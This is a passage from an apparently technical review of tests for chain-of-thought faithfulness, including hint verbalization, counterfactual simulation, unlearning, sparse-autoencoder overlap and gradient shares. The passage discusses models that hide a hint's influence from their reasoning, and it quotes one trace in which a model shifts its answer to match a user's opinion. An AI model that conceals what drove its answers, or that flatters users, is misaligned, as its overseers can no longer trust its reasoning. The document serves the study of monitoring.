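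Training can also change which answers the rate covers. Suppose hints change 100 answers and the reasoning admits 60 of them. If training makes the model resist 50 of the hints it used to admit, the rate falls from 60% to 20%, although the model hides the same 40 as before. Gema and colleagues avoid this problem by also reporting how often a model follows a hint without saying so, as a share of all the hinted prompts they analyse:

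$$\text{unverbalized adoption} = \text{share of answers that follow the hint} \times (1 - \text{verbalization rate})$$

A study of saliency training should report this number too.

Response length also complicates these tests. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that reasoning models acknowledge cues more often than other models, with large differences between cues. Responses that didn't acknowledge a cue were shorter than those that did in 69% of comparisons for a Gemini model, 73% for DeepSeek and 82% for Qwen. Chen and colleagues instead found longer reasoning when the model hid the hint. Either way, comparing models that write different amounts can mislead, so the length-matched comparison that Höth and colleagues made is relevant here too.

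Unlike a corruption test, a hint test measures the accuracy of the description, but only about the hint's influence. A trace could be right about that and wrong about everything else. A model could also score 100% if every trace contained the statement that the hint decided the answer, because the rate excludes the cases where that would be false.

### What counts as acknowledging a hint?

Tens of thousands of traces are too many for people to read, so researchers use a program or another language model to decide which ones acknowledge the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces. A keyword search gave an overall acknowledgement rate of 74.4%. Sending the traces without a keyword match to a panel of three language models raised the rate to 82.6%. Using Claude Sonnet 4 to classify every trace gave a rate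 of 69.7%.

The classifiers disagreed much more on some types of hint than in their overall rates. With hints from a professor, the keyword search plus panel gave 97.3% and Claude gave 53.9%. Cohen's kappa was 0.06, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For hints about an automated grading system, kappa was 0.42. The choice of classifier also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first out of 12 with the keyword search plus panel and seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

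Most of the disagreement over professor hints is about traces that mention the professor's choice of B, then work through the chemistry and conclude that it also leads to B. The keyword search counts these traces as acknowledging the hint, but Claude does not, because they present the analysis as the reason for the answer. Young considers both readings defensible and had no human labels to compare them with. Claude's stricter reading seems better for measuring faithfulness, because the model gave a different answer without the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. The looser reading is also useful for monitoring, since a mention at least alerts the reader to the hint.

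Using the same classifier before and after saliency training would not fully solve the problem, because training can change how the model writes. If the model starts to write "prof: B" instead of "the professor suggested B", a keyword search may miss the mention, which would lower the measured faithfulness. If the model leaves out its independent analysis but keeps the mention, a stricter judge may give it a higher faithfulness score.

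### Is leaving out a hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava accept that models often leave hints out of their reasoning but dispute that this makes it unfaithful. A short text can't describe everything that happens in a large network, so a trace without the hint may be accurate but incomplete. In their main experiments, which used three small models, the usual hint test classified at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful. They then replaced those traces with dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings and about 60% in one.

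They count traces as faithful by a second standard if removing them changed the answer. But the dots test measures whether a trace influences the answer, while the hint test measures whether it discloses the hint, so a trace can easily pass one and fail the other. The result shows that these traces affected the answer, but not that their content was accurate.

Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is that a model which has merely left something out should mention it if given more chances. They had each model answer the same hinted question 128 times. If n of the answers follow the hint and c of those mention it, then

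$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

One test measures the probability that at least one of k randomly chosen traces mentions the hint. With 16 traces and the professor hint, this probability reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. Using more traces made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or in a pattern of black squares.

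Faithful@k rises with k even if the model rarely mentions the hint. If each trace has a 10% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. Zaman and Srivastava reply that, if repeated sampling alone explained the rise, the score should also rise for the other hints. But if the chance of mentioning one of those hints is one in a thousand per trace, the chance across 16 traces is still only 1.6%. Different base rates could therefore fully explain the different curves. Sampling more traces also doesn't make any single trace longer, so the rise is not evidence that tight length limits caused the omissions. A person monitoring a model usually reads one trace, so faithful@1 is the relevant score for monitoring.

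Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a cause is different from stating a false one, and that a verbalization rate doesn't distinguish the two. But the difference often matters little for oversight. If a professor's opinion decided the model's answer, a trace that omits that opinion misleads the reader about why the model chose the answer, even if every sentence in the trace is true.

### Predicting the answer to a different question

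If reasoning text accurately describes what an answer depends on, a reader should be able to use it to predict what the model would do in a slightly different case. Counterfactual simulation tests this directly. In the version of Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, a model answers an original question $x_o$, producing reasoning $r_o$ and answer $y_o$. It also answers an altered question $x_c$, giving $y_c$. A second model g, the simulator, sees everything except $y_c$ and tries to predict it:

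$$F_{\text{reasoning}} = \mathbf{1}[g(x_o, r_o, y_o, x_c) = y_c], \qquad F_{\text{outcome}} = \mathbf{1}[g(x_o, y_o, x_c) = y_c]$$

One test compares how well a simulator predicts a model's answers with and without seeing the model's reasoning. Each prediction scores 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The average score with the reasoning minus the average score without it shows how much the reasoning helps. The score without the reasoning is needed as a baseline because a capable simulator can often predict an answer by solving the question itself.

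This test can give credit to text that accurately describes the model's reasoning but has no influence on its answer. Suppose a model wrongly believes that the perimeter of a right triangle is twice the sum of its two legs, and writes this down after working out the answer internally. Deleting the text would not change the answer, so a corruption test would give it a low score. But a reader could use the text to correctly predict that the model will answer 46 for legs of 8 and 15.

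Hase and Potts used two kinds of altered question. In the simpler kind, the original question contains a hint and the altered one doesn't, so the simulator has to work out whether the hint made a difference. Most answers don't depend on the hint, which makes plain accuracy misleading. For example, if hints change 20% of answers and the simulator detects 12% of those, with false alarms on 2% of the rest, it is still right 81% of the time. Hase and Potts instead report the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers that the simulator catches and the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears:

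$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \times (1 - \text{FPR})}$$

In the example, this is only 34%. Unlike the verbalization rate, it also penalizes a model that always claims to have used the hint.

They then trained models to make their reasoning more useful to the simulator. When a trace misled the simulator, the model rewrote the trace to state the hint's influence, and training favoured the rewritten version. On a set of logic questions, the share of hint-driven answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that the simulator caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. The simulator without access to the reasoning did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning text. In one example, the trained model first writes that eating a husband's doughnut was wrong, then writes that it will adjust its response to match the user's opinion,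 and finally answers that eating the doughnut was fine.

The gain was much smaller for hints against an answer, such as a code comment marking it as incorrect. In a test with Qwen3-235B, G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one.

The other kind of altered question is a related one written by a language model, for example by swapping "most" for "least". Hase and Potts kept only questions on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the right answer, so that the simulator had to learn something from the reasoning. Training raised the simulator's accuracy by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the reasoning's own contribution rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3 points. On the other two, the simulator improved without seeing the reasoning, which means the model's answers had become more predictable. Training brought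 no improvement on a fifth dataset of exam questions.

A contribution of 1.5 points before training is very small. The reasoning may contain little information about how the model would answer other questions, or the simulator may be too weak to use that information. A stronger simulator could help distinguish these explanations. Until one is tried, the version with general questions may not be sensitive enough to detect a modest effect of saliency training.

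Counterfactual simulation is the most direct of these tests of accurate description, but it covers only what the answer depends on. The doughnut trace correctly discloses that the user's opinion decided the answer. The test doesn't establish whether the model really considered the opposite view first and then gave way, because a trace could list the right causes but give a false account of how the model combined them.

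The table covers the main behavioural tests. Tests labelled "influence" measure whether the reasoning affects the answer, and those labelled "description" measure whether the reasoning is accurate.

| Test | What researchers change | What they measure | Known confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the reasoning short | Influence: how often the answer changes | Models that can answer without reasoning score low |
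| Mistake injection | Put an error in one step | Influence: how often the answer changes | Correcting the error looks like ignoring it |
| Paraphrasing | Reword part of the reasoning | Influence of exact wording: change in accuracy | Invented reasoning also survives rewording |
| Filler replacement | Replace the reasoning with dots | Influence: change in the answer or in accuracy | Some models can compute at the dots |
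| NLDD | Put an error in one step and delete the later ones | Influence: loss of confidence in the correct answer | Deleted steps, or earlier steps that were already enough |
| Hint verbalization | Add a hint to the prompt | Description: share of changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint | Classifier, wording of the hint, chance matches and length |
| faithful@k | Add a hint and sample many traces | Description: chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint | Rises with k even if most traces hide the hint |
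| Counterfactual simulation | Alter the question | Description: how much the reasoning helps predict the new answer | The simulator's ability, and answers it can predict without the reasoning |

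## Which tests look inside the model?

Working out how a model combined the causes of its answer requires some view of its computation, which behavioural tests don't provide. Researchers have compared explanations with the prompt tokens that influenced the answer, the knowledge stored in the weights, and the activity of features and components inside the network. These tests need probabilities, weights or activations that companies rarely share, so the evidence comes from open models, most of them small.

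### Do the answer and the explanation use the same prompt tokens?

The idea behind CC-SHAP, a score from Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, is that a faithful explanation should draw on the same parts of the prompt as the answer. The method estimates the Shapley value $\phi_j$ of each prompt token j, once for the answer and once for every token of the explanation. It then turns each set of values into shares:

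$$r_j = \frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

Averaging the shares over the explanation's tokens gives one list of contributions for the explanation, $c^E$, to set beside the list for the answer, $c^A$. The score is their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{c^A \cdot c^E}{\lVert c^A \rVert\, \lVert c^E \rVert}$$

Suppose the triangle problem has only three prompt tokens, "5", "12" and the false total "32", and the model answers 32. The Shapley values for the answer are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.40, so the shares are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The explanation describes Pythagoras's theorem in two tokens, whose shares are (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), which average to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The score is 0.17 / (0.81 × 0.65), or about 0.32. If the model had instead written that it took the total from the prompt, the shares might be (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), and the score would be 0.99.

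CC-SHAP can therefore detect a hint that affects the answer directly, while a saliency score for the reasoning tokens can't. CC-SHAP is much worse at detecting nudged reasoning. If a professor's guess steers every step as well as the answer, both lists give the guess heavy weight, so the score is high even though the text never mentions the guess. The calculation also leaves out the explanation's meaning. "I used the total in the prompt" and "I ignored the total in the prompt" could score about the same, because both depend on the 32.

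Parcalabescu and Frank ran the test on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. Most scores were between −0.2 and 0.2, and chat models tended to score higher than their base models. The highest score in their main results was 0.35, for GPT-2, a 2019 model, on a task where its accuracy was 49% and guessing would give 50%. Editing GPT-2's input hardly changes its output, so its consistency probably comes from treating most inputs alike.

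### Self-consistency and faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the existing tests, including their own, measure self-consistency (agreement between a model's answers and its explanations) rather than faithfulness. A model could learn to produce matching answers and explanations using separate sets of parameters. Its explanations would then pass every consistency test without describing how it reached its answers. A model could also use the same parameters for both and still contradict itself. Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

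The argument that consistency isn't sufficient for faithfulness is convincing. The claim that it is necessary is less secure, at least when researchers measure consistency with CC-SHAP. An honest explanation of a multiple-choice answer may have to cover why the other options are wrong, using wording from those options that may have contributed very little to the chosen letter. Parcalabescu and Frank also concede that looking inside the model doesn't settle how much the computations behind the answer and the explanation can differ before the explanation stops being faithful.

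CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example, which is too slow for training. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) used two faster attribution methods instead: LIME, which masks random sets of tokens and fits a linear model to the effects, and a version of integrated gradients. For each question, the model wrote five explanations after its answer, so they are not chains of thought. Admoni and colleagues ranked the explanations by how closely the prompt tokens' order of importance for the explanation matched their order for the answer, then trained the model to prefer the best explanation over the worst.

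On a set of commonsense questions, preference training raised the average rank correlation for Llama-3.1-8B under LIME from 0.18 to 0.21, and raised the average for the worst of the five explanations from 0.05 to 0.08. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Training the model only to imitate the best explanations lowered the average rank correlation to 0.11. The gains from preference training carried over to question sets that the model had not trained on.

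However, the results did not carry over between attribution methods. LIME and integrated gradients picked the same best explanation only about 20% of the time, and their top three choices overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five explanations would agree this much on average, though Admoni and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate.

They argue that the training did not exploit quirks of one method, because cosine similarity, which was not part of the training signal, also improved. But they calculated cosine similarity and rank correlation from the same attribution scores, so any quirks would affect both. Anyone who trains on saliency should at least check the result with a different attribution method.

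### Erasing a step from the weights

Deleting a fact from the reasoning text doesn't stop the model from recalling it. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore distinguish contextual faithfulness, which researchers test by changing the text, from parametric faithfulness, which they test by changing the weights. Their own test is parametric and has four stages:

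1. The model answers a multiple-choice question directly and then again with a chain of thought. The test uses only questions on which the two answers agree.
2. A program splits the chain of thought into sentences.
3. For each sentence, a fresh copy of the model goes through five rounds of training that make the sentence's content words less probable. The training changes only one matrix per layer, in a part of the network that seems to store facts, and a penalty discourages changes to the model's output on other text.
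4. The altered copy answers the question directly, with no chain of thought.

With y for the original answer, M for the original model and $M_i$ for the copy that has unlearned sentence i, a sentence's score is the fall in the answer's probability:

$$\text{FF-SOFT}_i = p_M(y) - p_{M_i}(y)$$

A second score, FF-HARD, covers the whole chain of thought. It is 1 if unlearning any of the sentences changes the answer and 0 otherwise.

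In the unlearning test, the altered model answers without any reasoning text. Like counterfactual simulation, the test can therefore rate accurate text as faithful even if that text had no influence on the answer, which makes it a useful check on the claim that faithful text must be salient.

Tutek and colleagues tested four models with three to eight billion parameters. Unlearning lowered the probability of the target sentences by 19% to 72% on average. At least 94% of answers to other questions from the same dataset stayed the same, and accuracy on a general exam benchmark fell by no more than 0.3 percentage points. The table shows the percentage of chains of thought for which the answer changed under unlearning and under mistake injection.

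| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenbookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 40 / 16 | 44 / 18 | 29 / 30 | 31 / 32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 / 31 | 69 / 46 | 65 / 65 | 71 / 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 / 32 | 60 / 36 | 45 / 37 | 48 / 30 |
| Phi-3-mini | 39 / 28 | 46 / 38 | 54 / 52 | 22 / 50 |

Unlearning changed the answer more often in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Tutek and colleagues regard their percentages as lower bounds on faithfulness, because an unchanged answer could mean that the unlearning failed, that the model had another valid way to reach the answer, or that the text was unfaithful.

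The percentages could also be too high. FF-HARD requires only one sentence to matter, so longer chains of thought have more chances to pass. That sentence can be the last one, which often just states the answer. In an example from Tutek and colleagues, unlearning the sentence that stated the answer made the answer less probable. We would expect this whether or not the earlier sentences were accurate.

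They also found that answers changed more often where unlearning was more effective (a correlation of 0.94), which they took as a sign that the reasoning was generally faithful. But stronger unlearning may simply damage more of the model's stored information about the topic. Their check on other questions wouldn't detect this, because most of those questions are about other topics. A better control would be to unlearn a true, relevant sentence that the model did not write. If that changed the answer just as often, the test would be detecting relevant information rather than an accurate account of what the model used.

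GPT-4o mini judged that the altered models' new reasoning supported a different answer in 67% to 94% of cases, which also suggests that unlearning changed more than the wording. But this result is mostly expected, because Tutek and colleagues had selected cases in which the altered model reached a new answer both with and without reasoning. Human ratings of how well each sentence supported the answer had a correlation of only 0.15 with FF-SOFT, but this doesn't count against the test, because such ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

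Unlearning is poorly suited to testing mathematical reasoning. Tutek and colleagues chose questions in ordinary language because facts are easier to unlearn than arithmetic. A model can lose the fact that cisplatin damages hearing without losing much else. But it probably computes 25 + 144 with the same machinery it uses for other sums, so trying to erase that step would either fail or damage its arithmetic in general. The same is probably true of code, where a step such as "loop over the list and keep the largest value" describes a general skill. Much of the evidence on saliency training comes from maths problems, so unlearning can't check much of it.

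The first stage of the test also excludes every question on which the reasoning changed the answer. These include the hard problems where reasoning text is most informative, according to METR's results. Zaman and Srivastava later reused the test and also had to separate the usable questions from the rest.

Interpreting the result as faithfulness assumes that making a sentence less probable removes the belief it expresses. Unlearning targets nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers, so "the drug damages hearing" and "the drug does not damage hearing" have nearly the same target words. If unlearning either sentence disturbed what the model knows about the drug and hearing, both could pass the test even though they contradict each other.

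### Shared internal features

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for internal features that a model uses both when it answers directly and when it answers after a chain of thought. The paper finds them with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents one layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Many of the features correspond to a recognisable topic or function.

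Let a and b be the lists of feature activations at the position of the answer, without and with a chain of thought, and let $S_a$ and $S_b$ be the sets of active features. Three scores measure overlap:

$$\text{CC-SAE} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}, \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{|S_a \cap S_b|}{|S_a \cup S_b|}, \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S_a} b_i}{\sum_{i \in S_a} a_i}$$

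A fourth score is causal. It removes the shared features from the activations while the model answers directly, and records how far the answer's probability falls:

$$\Delta p = p(\text{answer}) - p(\text{answer without the features in } S_a \cap S_b)$$

With four features and activations of a = (3, 2, 0, 1) and b = (2, 0, 4, 1), CC-SAE is 0.41, and Jaccard and Recall are both 0.5. The shared features are the first and fourth. If removing them lowers the answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.3, Δp is 0.6.

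Wang and colleagues tested five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Feature overlap (CC-SAE) was fairly high, but it was a weak predictor of causal effect (Δp). Among examples with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median causal effect, compared with about 50% expected by chance, a relative increase of only 8%. To find out whether shared features matter, a researcher has to remove them and measure the effect.

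Removing an equal number of randomly chosen features that were active in only one of the two conditions had almost no effect, so Δp does not just reflect damage to the network. But removing the most active features lowered the answer's probability slightly more than removing the shared ones did, so the shared features may matter mainly because they are among the most active.

A more basic difficulty is that Wang and colleagues, like Tutek and colleagues, use only examples where the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. Features that make that answer more probable are likely to be active both times, regardless of what the model writes. For example, the model that has memorised the triangle's perimeter and writes out the Pythagorean steps without using them could have the same features active in both conditions, and removing those features could make 30 much less probable.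 Δp would then be high even though the chain of thought misdescribes the computation. Wang and colleagues did check that the shared features don't merely encode the letter of the chosen option, but a feature can make an answer more probable without encoding its letter. They describe Δp as a measure of causal feature reuse and don't claim that it settles what faithfulness is.

The score also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Δp differed by as much as 0.3 between neighbouring layers. Wang and colleagues suggest reporting either the average or the highest score across layers, but the highest score would make a model look more faithful than it does at most layers.

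An automated method wrote a short description of each feature. For a question about the decline of Chinese folk art, the shared features in Gemma-2-9B included one for Chinese names in Latin letters, one for academic terms about cultural heritage, and one for exam-style text translated from Chinese. Some features matched the content of the chain of thought, but causally important ones did not always appear in it. This is not necessarily a flaw in the text, because nobody would expect an explanation of the answer to mention Latin letters. Deciding which features a faithful explanation should mention requires a separate standard and accurate feature descriptions.

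### Do the same components produce the choice and the report?

For chains of thought, researchers seldom know what the correct description would be. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) built a setting where they do know, although it involves reports of preferences rather than reasoning text. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character had random hidden weights on five attributes, such as noise and price. The researchers used the model's choices to estimate the weights it was using, then asked it to state them in a separate conversation.

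The model learned to make the intended choices before it learned to report the weights behind them accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its stated weights correlated at only about 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although training never included any reports.

Atkinson and colleagues then froze these two versions of the model and gave each a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, trained on one new character. They kept 32 pairs of one faithful and one unfaithful adapter, where both chose well. They used a form of integrated gradients to score how much each part of the adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.34 for faithful models and 0.08 for unfaithful ones. Contributions to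 both tasks peaked at layer 38 of 64 in the faithful models, but in the unfaithful models the contributions to the choices peaked 11 layers later than those to the reports.

This is good evidence that shared components and accurate reports can occur together. But every faithful adapter was built on the later version of the model and every unfaithful one on the earlier version, so anything else that changed over those 2,000 steps could have contributed to the gap. Comparing characters within the earlier version avoids this problem. Some characters' reports were much more accurate than others, but the correlation between accuracy and similarity across the 100 characters was only 0.197 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.375). Similarity accounts for about 4% of the variation in accuracy, far too little to decide whether to trust a particular report.

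The gap between the groups also depended on the number of steps in the integrated gradients. It was 0.31 with four steps and 0.10 with three. With one step, which is a single gradient calculation, it was 0.06 and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Atkinson and colleagues consider it an advantage that their measure doesn't require anyone to read the report. But the same components could produce a report that is systematically wrong. In the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, stated weights correlated negatively with actual ones, so the models' reports tended to reverse their actual preferences. A model that read the right preference but reversed its sign could still have high similarity.

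### Detectors trained on labelled traces

Some researchers train a detector on labeled traces instead of defining a score in advance. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses circuit tracing, which maps how features in one layer contribute to features in later layers and to the next token. Tracing every token takes too much memory for long texts, so the method traces a few from each sentence, selecting them based on how uncertain the model is and how much replacing them changes what follows. It then builds two graphs with sentences as nodes, one from the circuits and one from the model's activations as it processes the sentences. The more the graphs differ, the more likely the detector is to classify the trace as unfaithful.

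The detector was right on 69% to 78% of traces, depending on the dataset, and did better than corruption tests and a language model acting as a judge. But its labels came from people who read the traces and looked for signs such as reasoning that seemed to justify a fixed answer. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, such labels measure how faithful the text looks. Shen and colleagues trained the distance between the graphs to fit these labels, so a large distance doesn't independently show that the text doesn't match the computation. The text graph also comes from the model's activations, so the method never compares a sentence's meaning with what the network did.

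The accuracy is also less impressive than it looks. Across the whole benchmark, 60% to 77% of the traces in each dataset are labeled "faithful", so calling every trace faithful would be nearly as accurate on some datasets. The share may differ for traces from Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Shen and colleagues used.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents VERITAS, a more recent detector that aims to describe the model's computation in words. It uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an internal state makes the model more likely to produce later. Wang, He and colleagues compare the average states for faithful and unfaithful traces on the same question and find the words that best match the difference. For instance, "text", "provided" and "assess" point towards faithful traces. A simple classifier then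 predicts whether a new trace is faithful from how strongly its states match these words, at which layers and at which points in the text.

VERITAS averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.75 across five datasets with one model's activations and 0.74 with another's. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful traces. Four of the datasets use the same human labels as Shen and colleagues. The fifth has better labels, because it contains only traces whose answers followed a planted hint and labels each trace by whether it acknowledges the hint. On that dataset, VERITAS scored 0.85 with Qwen3's activations, compared with 0.82 for a plain classifier on the activations at the end of the text.

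The name "verbalising model's computation" is misleading, though, because for most traces the activations come from a model that did not write them. The researchers gave each question and its finished chain of thought to Qwen3-4B or Llama-3.1-8B and recorded the activations as that model processed the text. Ten models had written the traces with hints, and four had written the others. VERITAS may therefore be a good classifier of texts, but for most traces its results can't show whether the reasoning matches the computation of the model that wrote it. Llama-3.1-8B wrote some of the traces with human labels, so comparing the detector's accuracy on those with its accuracy on the rest would show whether using activations from the model that wrote a trace improves detection.

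## Do gradient scores agree with independent tests?

Gradient scores take one backward pass per trace, which is far less computation than unlearning or circuit tracing. These scores could replace slower tests if they agreed with independent evidence about whether reasoning is accurate. The closest comparison is by Jia and colleagues, who measured how much of the answer's gradient falls on the reasoning and, separately, how often the reasoning disclosed a hint or a shortcut. They did this for two existing models and then throughout training.

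### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia and colleagues set three requirements for faithful reasoning. With P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, they are:

- Sufficiency: the reasoning contains enough information to determine the answer. The entropy H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer that remains for someone who has the reasoning, is low.
- Completeness: the prompt tells that person almost nothing more about the answer. The conditional mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
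- Necessity: the answer depends causally on the reasoning, so changing the reasoning changes the answer.

If a model recalls the triangle problem's answer, 30, and then writes out the Pythagorean steps, its reasoning is sufficient but not necessary. If the steps lead to 30 but the model answers 32 because of the false line in the prompt, its reasoning is incomplete.

Reasoning can meet all three requirements without showing where the answer came from. For example, the model might take 32 from the prompt, invent a calculation that comes to 32 and copy the result into its answer.

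### Turning the requirements into scores

To measure sufficiency, Jia and colleagues give the reasoning to a separate model q and compute the entropy of its answer, $H_q(A \mid C)$. If q assigns 50% to each of two answers, the entropy is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If it assigns 99% to one and 1% to the other, the entropy is 0.06. The sufficiency metric that Shanklin and colleagues describe instead uses the original model's own score, so it measures what that model can do with the retained text rather than what another reader could infer from it.

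For completeness and necessity, Jia and colleagues block part of the model's attention and measure how far the answer distribution moves, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\text{KL-DE} = D_{KL}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid C)\big), \qquad \text{KL-Nec} = D_{KL}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P)\big)$$

KL-DE (DE stands for direct effect) measures how much the answer probabilities change when the answer tokens can't attend to the prompt. KL-Nec measures the change when they can't attend to the reasoning. Suppose one of two possible answers has a probability of 0.9 normally, 0.6 without access to the prompt and 0.2 without access to the reasoning. KL-DE is then 0.23 and KL-Nec is 1.15. Faithful reasoning should have a low KL-DE and a high KL-Nec.

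KL-DE, like the mask in CASE, doesn't detect a hint's influence when it reaches the answer through the activations at the reasoning tokens. Wang and colleagues found that masking the question gave better accuracy than deleting it and having the model answer from the reasoning alone, perhaps because those activations carry information that isn't in the words.

The gradient measures need no masks. Take each token's gradient norm, calculated from the loss on the answer, and let $G_P$, $G_C$ and $G_A$ be the totals for the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. Then

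$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{G_P}{G_P + G_C + G_A}, \qquad \text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{G_C}{G_P + G_C + G_A}.$$

Grad-DE is the prompt's share of the gradient, and Grad-Nec is the reasoning's share. These two shares and the share on the answer's own tokens add up to one. If the answer's share is small or steady, Grad-Nec must rise when Grad-DE falls. Jia and colleagues describe completeness and necessity as logically independent, but the two scores they use for them measure nearly the same thing.

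When a model is nearly certain of its answer, all the gradients shrink together, and using shares mostly cancels this out because each gradient is divided by the total. In a model that Jia and colleagues trained to repair code, KL-DE depended strongly on how certain the model was, sometimes rising and sometimes falling, while Grad-DE changed much more smoothly. But a share doesn't show how strong the influence is overall, so the reasoning can have a share of 0.8 even if the answer barely responds to anything.

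A gradient also measures the response to a tiny change, not to the larger change in reasoning that a test of necessity requires. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* tested a related method, integrated gradients, against the effects of larger changes. It trained a small module to edit a model's activations so that the model behaved as if a suggestion had been added to the prompt or taken out. It then compared each edit's integrated gradients score with the effect of removing that edit. The median rank correlation was 0.58 for a Gemma model and 0.68 for a DeepSeek model. Using only the size of each edit gave 0.36 and 0.53. Each correlation used only ten edits. Five had the highest scores and five were chosen at random, which makes agreement easier than it would be among edits with similar scores.

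The same experiment showed one way a hidden influence can raise Grad-Nec. The suggestion was that the author of a story about a moral dilemma was in the wrong. It lowered Gemma's accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6%, but a keyword-assisted search of 500 responses found only 4 that acknowledged the suggestion. A substantial part of its influence passed through the question and filler tokens such as line breaks. Grad-Nec counts line breaks within the reasoning as reasoning, so the score rises when the final answer depends on them.

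### One ranking of two models

Jia and colleagues tested their scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with hints added. They kept only the questions on which the hint changed the model's answer. Four language models then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B acknowledged it in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient scores also rated Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but KL-Nec rated DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B higher.

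This is very weak evidence for the gradient scores. A coin toss would rank two models correctly half the time, and Grad-DE and Grad-Nec can hardly disagree with each other, so the second correct ranking adds little to the first. The statistically significant differences show only that the two models have different scores, as models with different sizes and training usually do. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, so testing five would make a correct ranking much less likely to occur by chance. Comparing traces from the same model would also help. Jia and colleagues had judged which traces acknowledged the hint and could have checked whether those had a higher Grad-Nec than traces that did not, but their validation compares only the two models.

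Jia and colleagues conclude from the reversed order that KL-Nec is unreliable, but it may have measured necessity correctly. A model that writes "I'll go with the hint" can usually get the same answer from the prompt alone, so removing its reasoning changes little. The model that discloses more could therefore need its reasoning less. The validation tests necessity against disclosure, so it can't distinguish this possibility from a faulty measure. They still used the result, along with KL-DE's instability, to choose the gradient scores as their main measures for the rest of the paper.

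### Longer reasoning gets a larger share

Grad-Nec adds up the gradient norms of all the reasoning tokens, so it can rise just because the reasoning is longer. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens with a gradient norm of 1 each, every reasoning token has a norm of 0.5, and the answer tokens are few enough to ignore.

| Reasoning tokens | Total on the prompt | Total on the reasoning | Grad-Nec |
|---|---|---|---|
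| 400 | 200 | 200 | 0.50 |
| 1,200 | 200 | 600 | 0.75 |

The influence per token is the same in both rows. Norms are never negative, so small values on thousands of unimportant tokens can't cancel out.

Jia and colleagues don't adjust for length or report how long the traces were. *S-GRPO* (2025), a paper on training models to stop reasoning earlier, reports that the same two models average 8,741 tokens (Qwen3-8B) and 6,034 tokens (the DeepSeek model) on GPQA without hints. Counting tokens would therefore have ranked the models in the same order as the gradient scores. Whether length explains much of the gap between the scores depends on the size of the gradients. With the prompt and norms from the table, these lengths would give shares of 0.96 and 0.94. If each reasoning token had a norm of 0.02 instead, they would give 0.47 and 0.38.

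Length can also favour the prompt. In *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated gradient shares in nearly the same way for AI agents that do simulated household tasks, run simulated science experiments or call software functions. The agents' prompts contain instructions and a history of earlier actions, so they are typically much longer than the reasoning, and they received 73% to 85% of the gradient. Liu and colleagues chose not to adjust for length because they wanted to measure the total training signal reaching each part.

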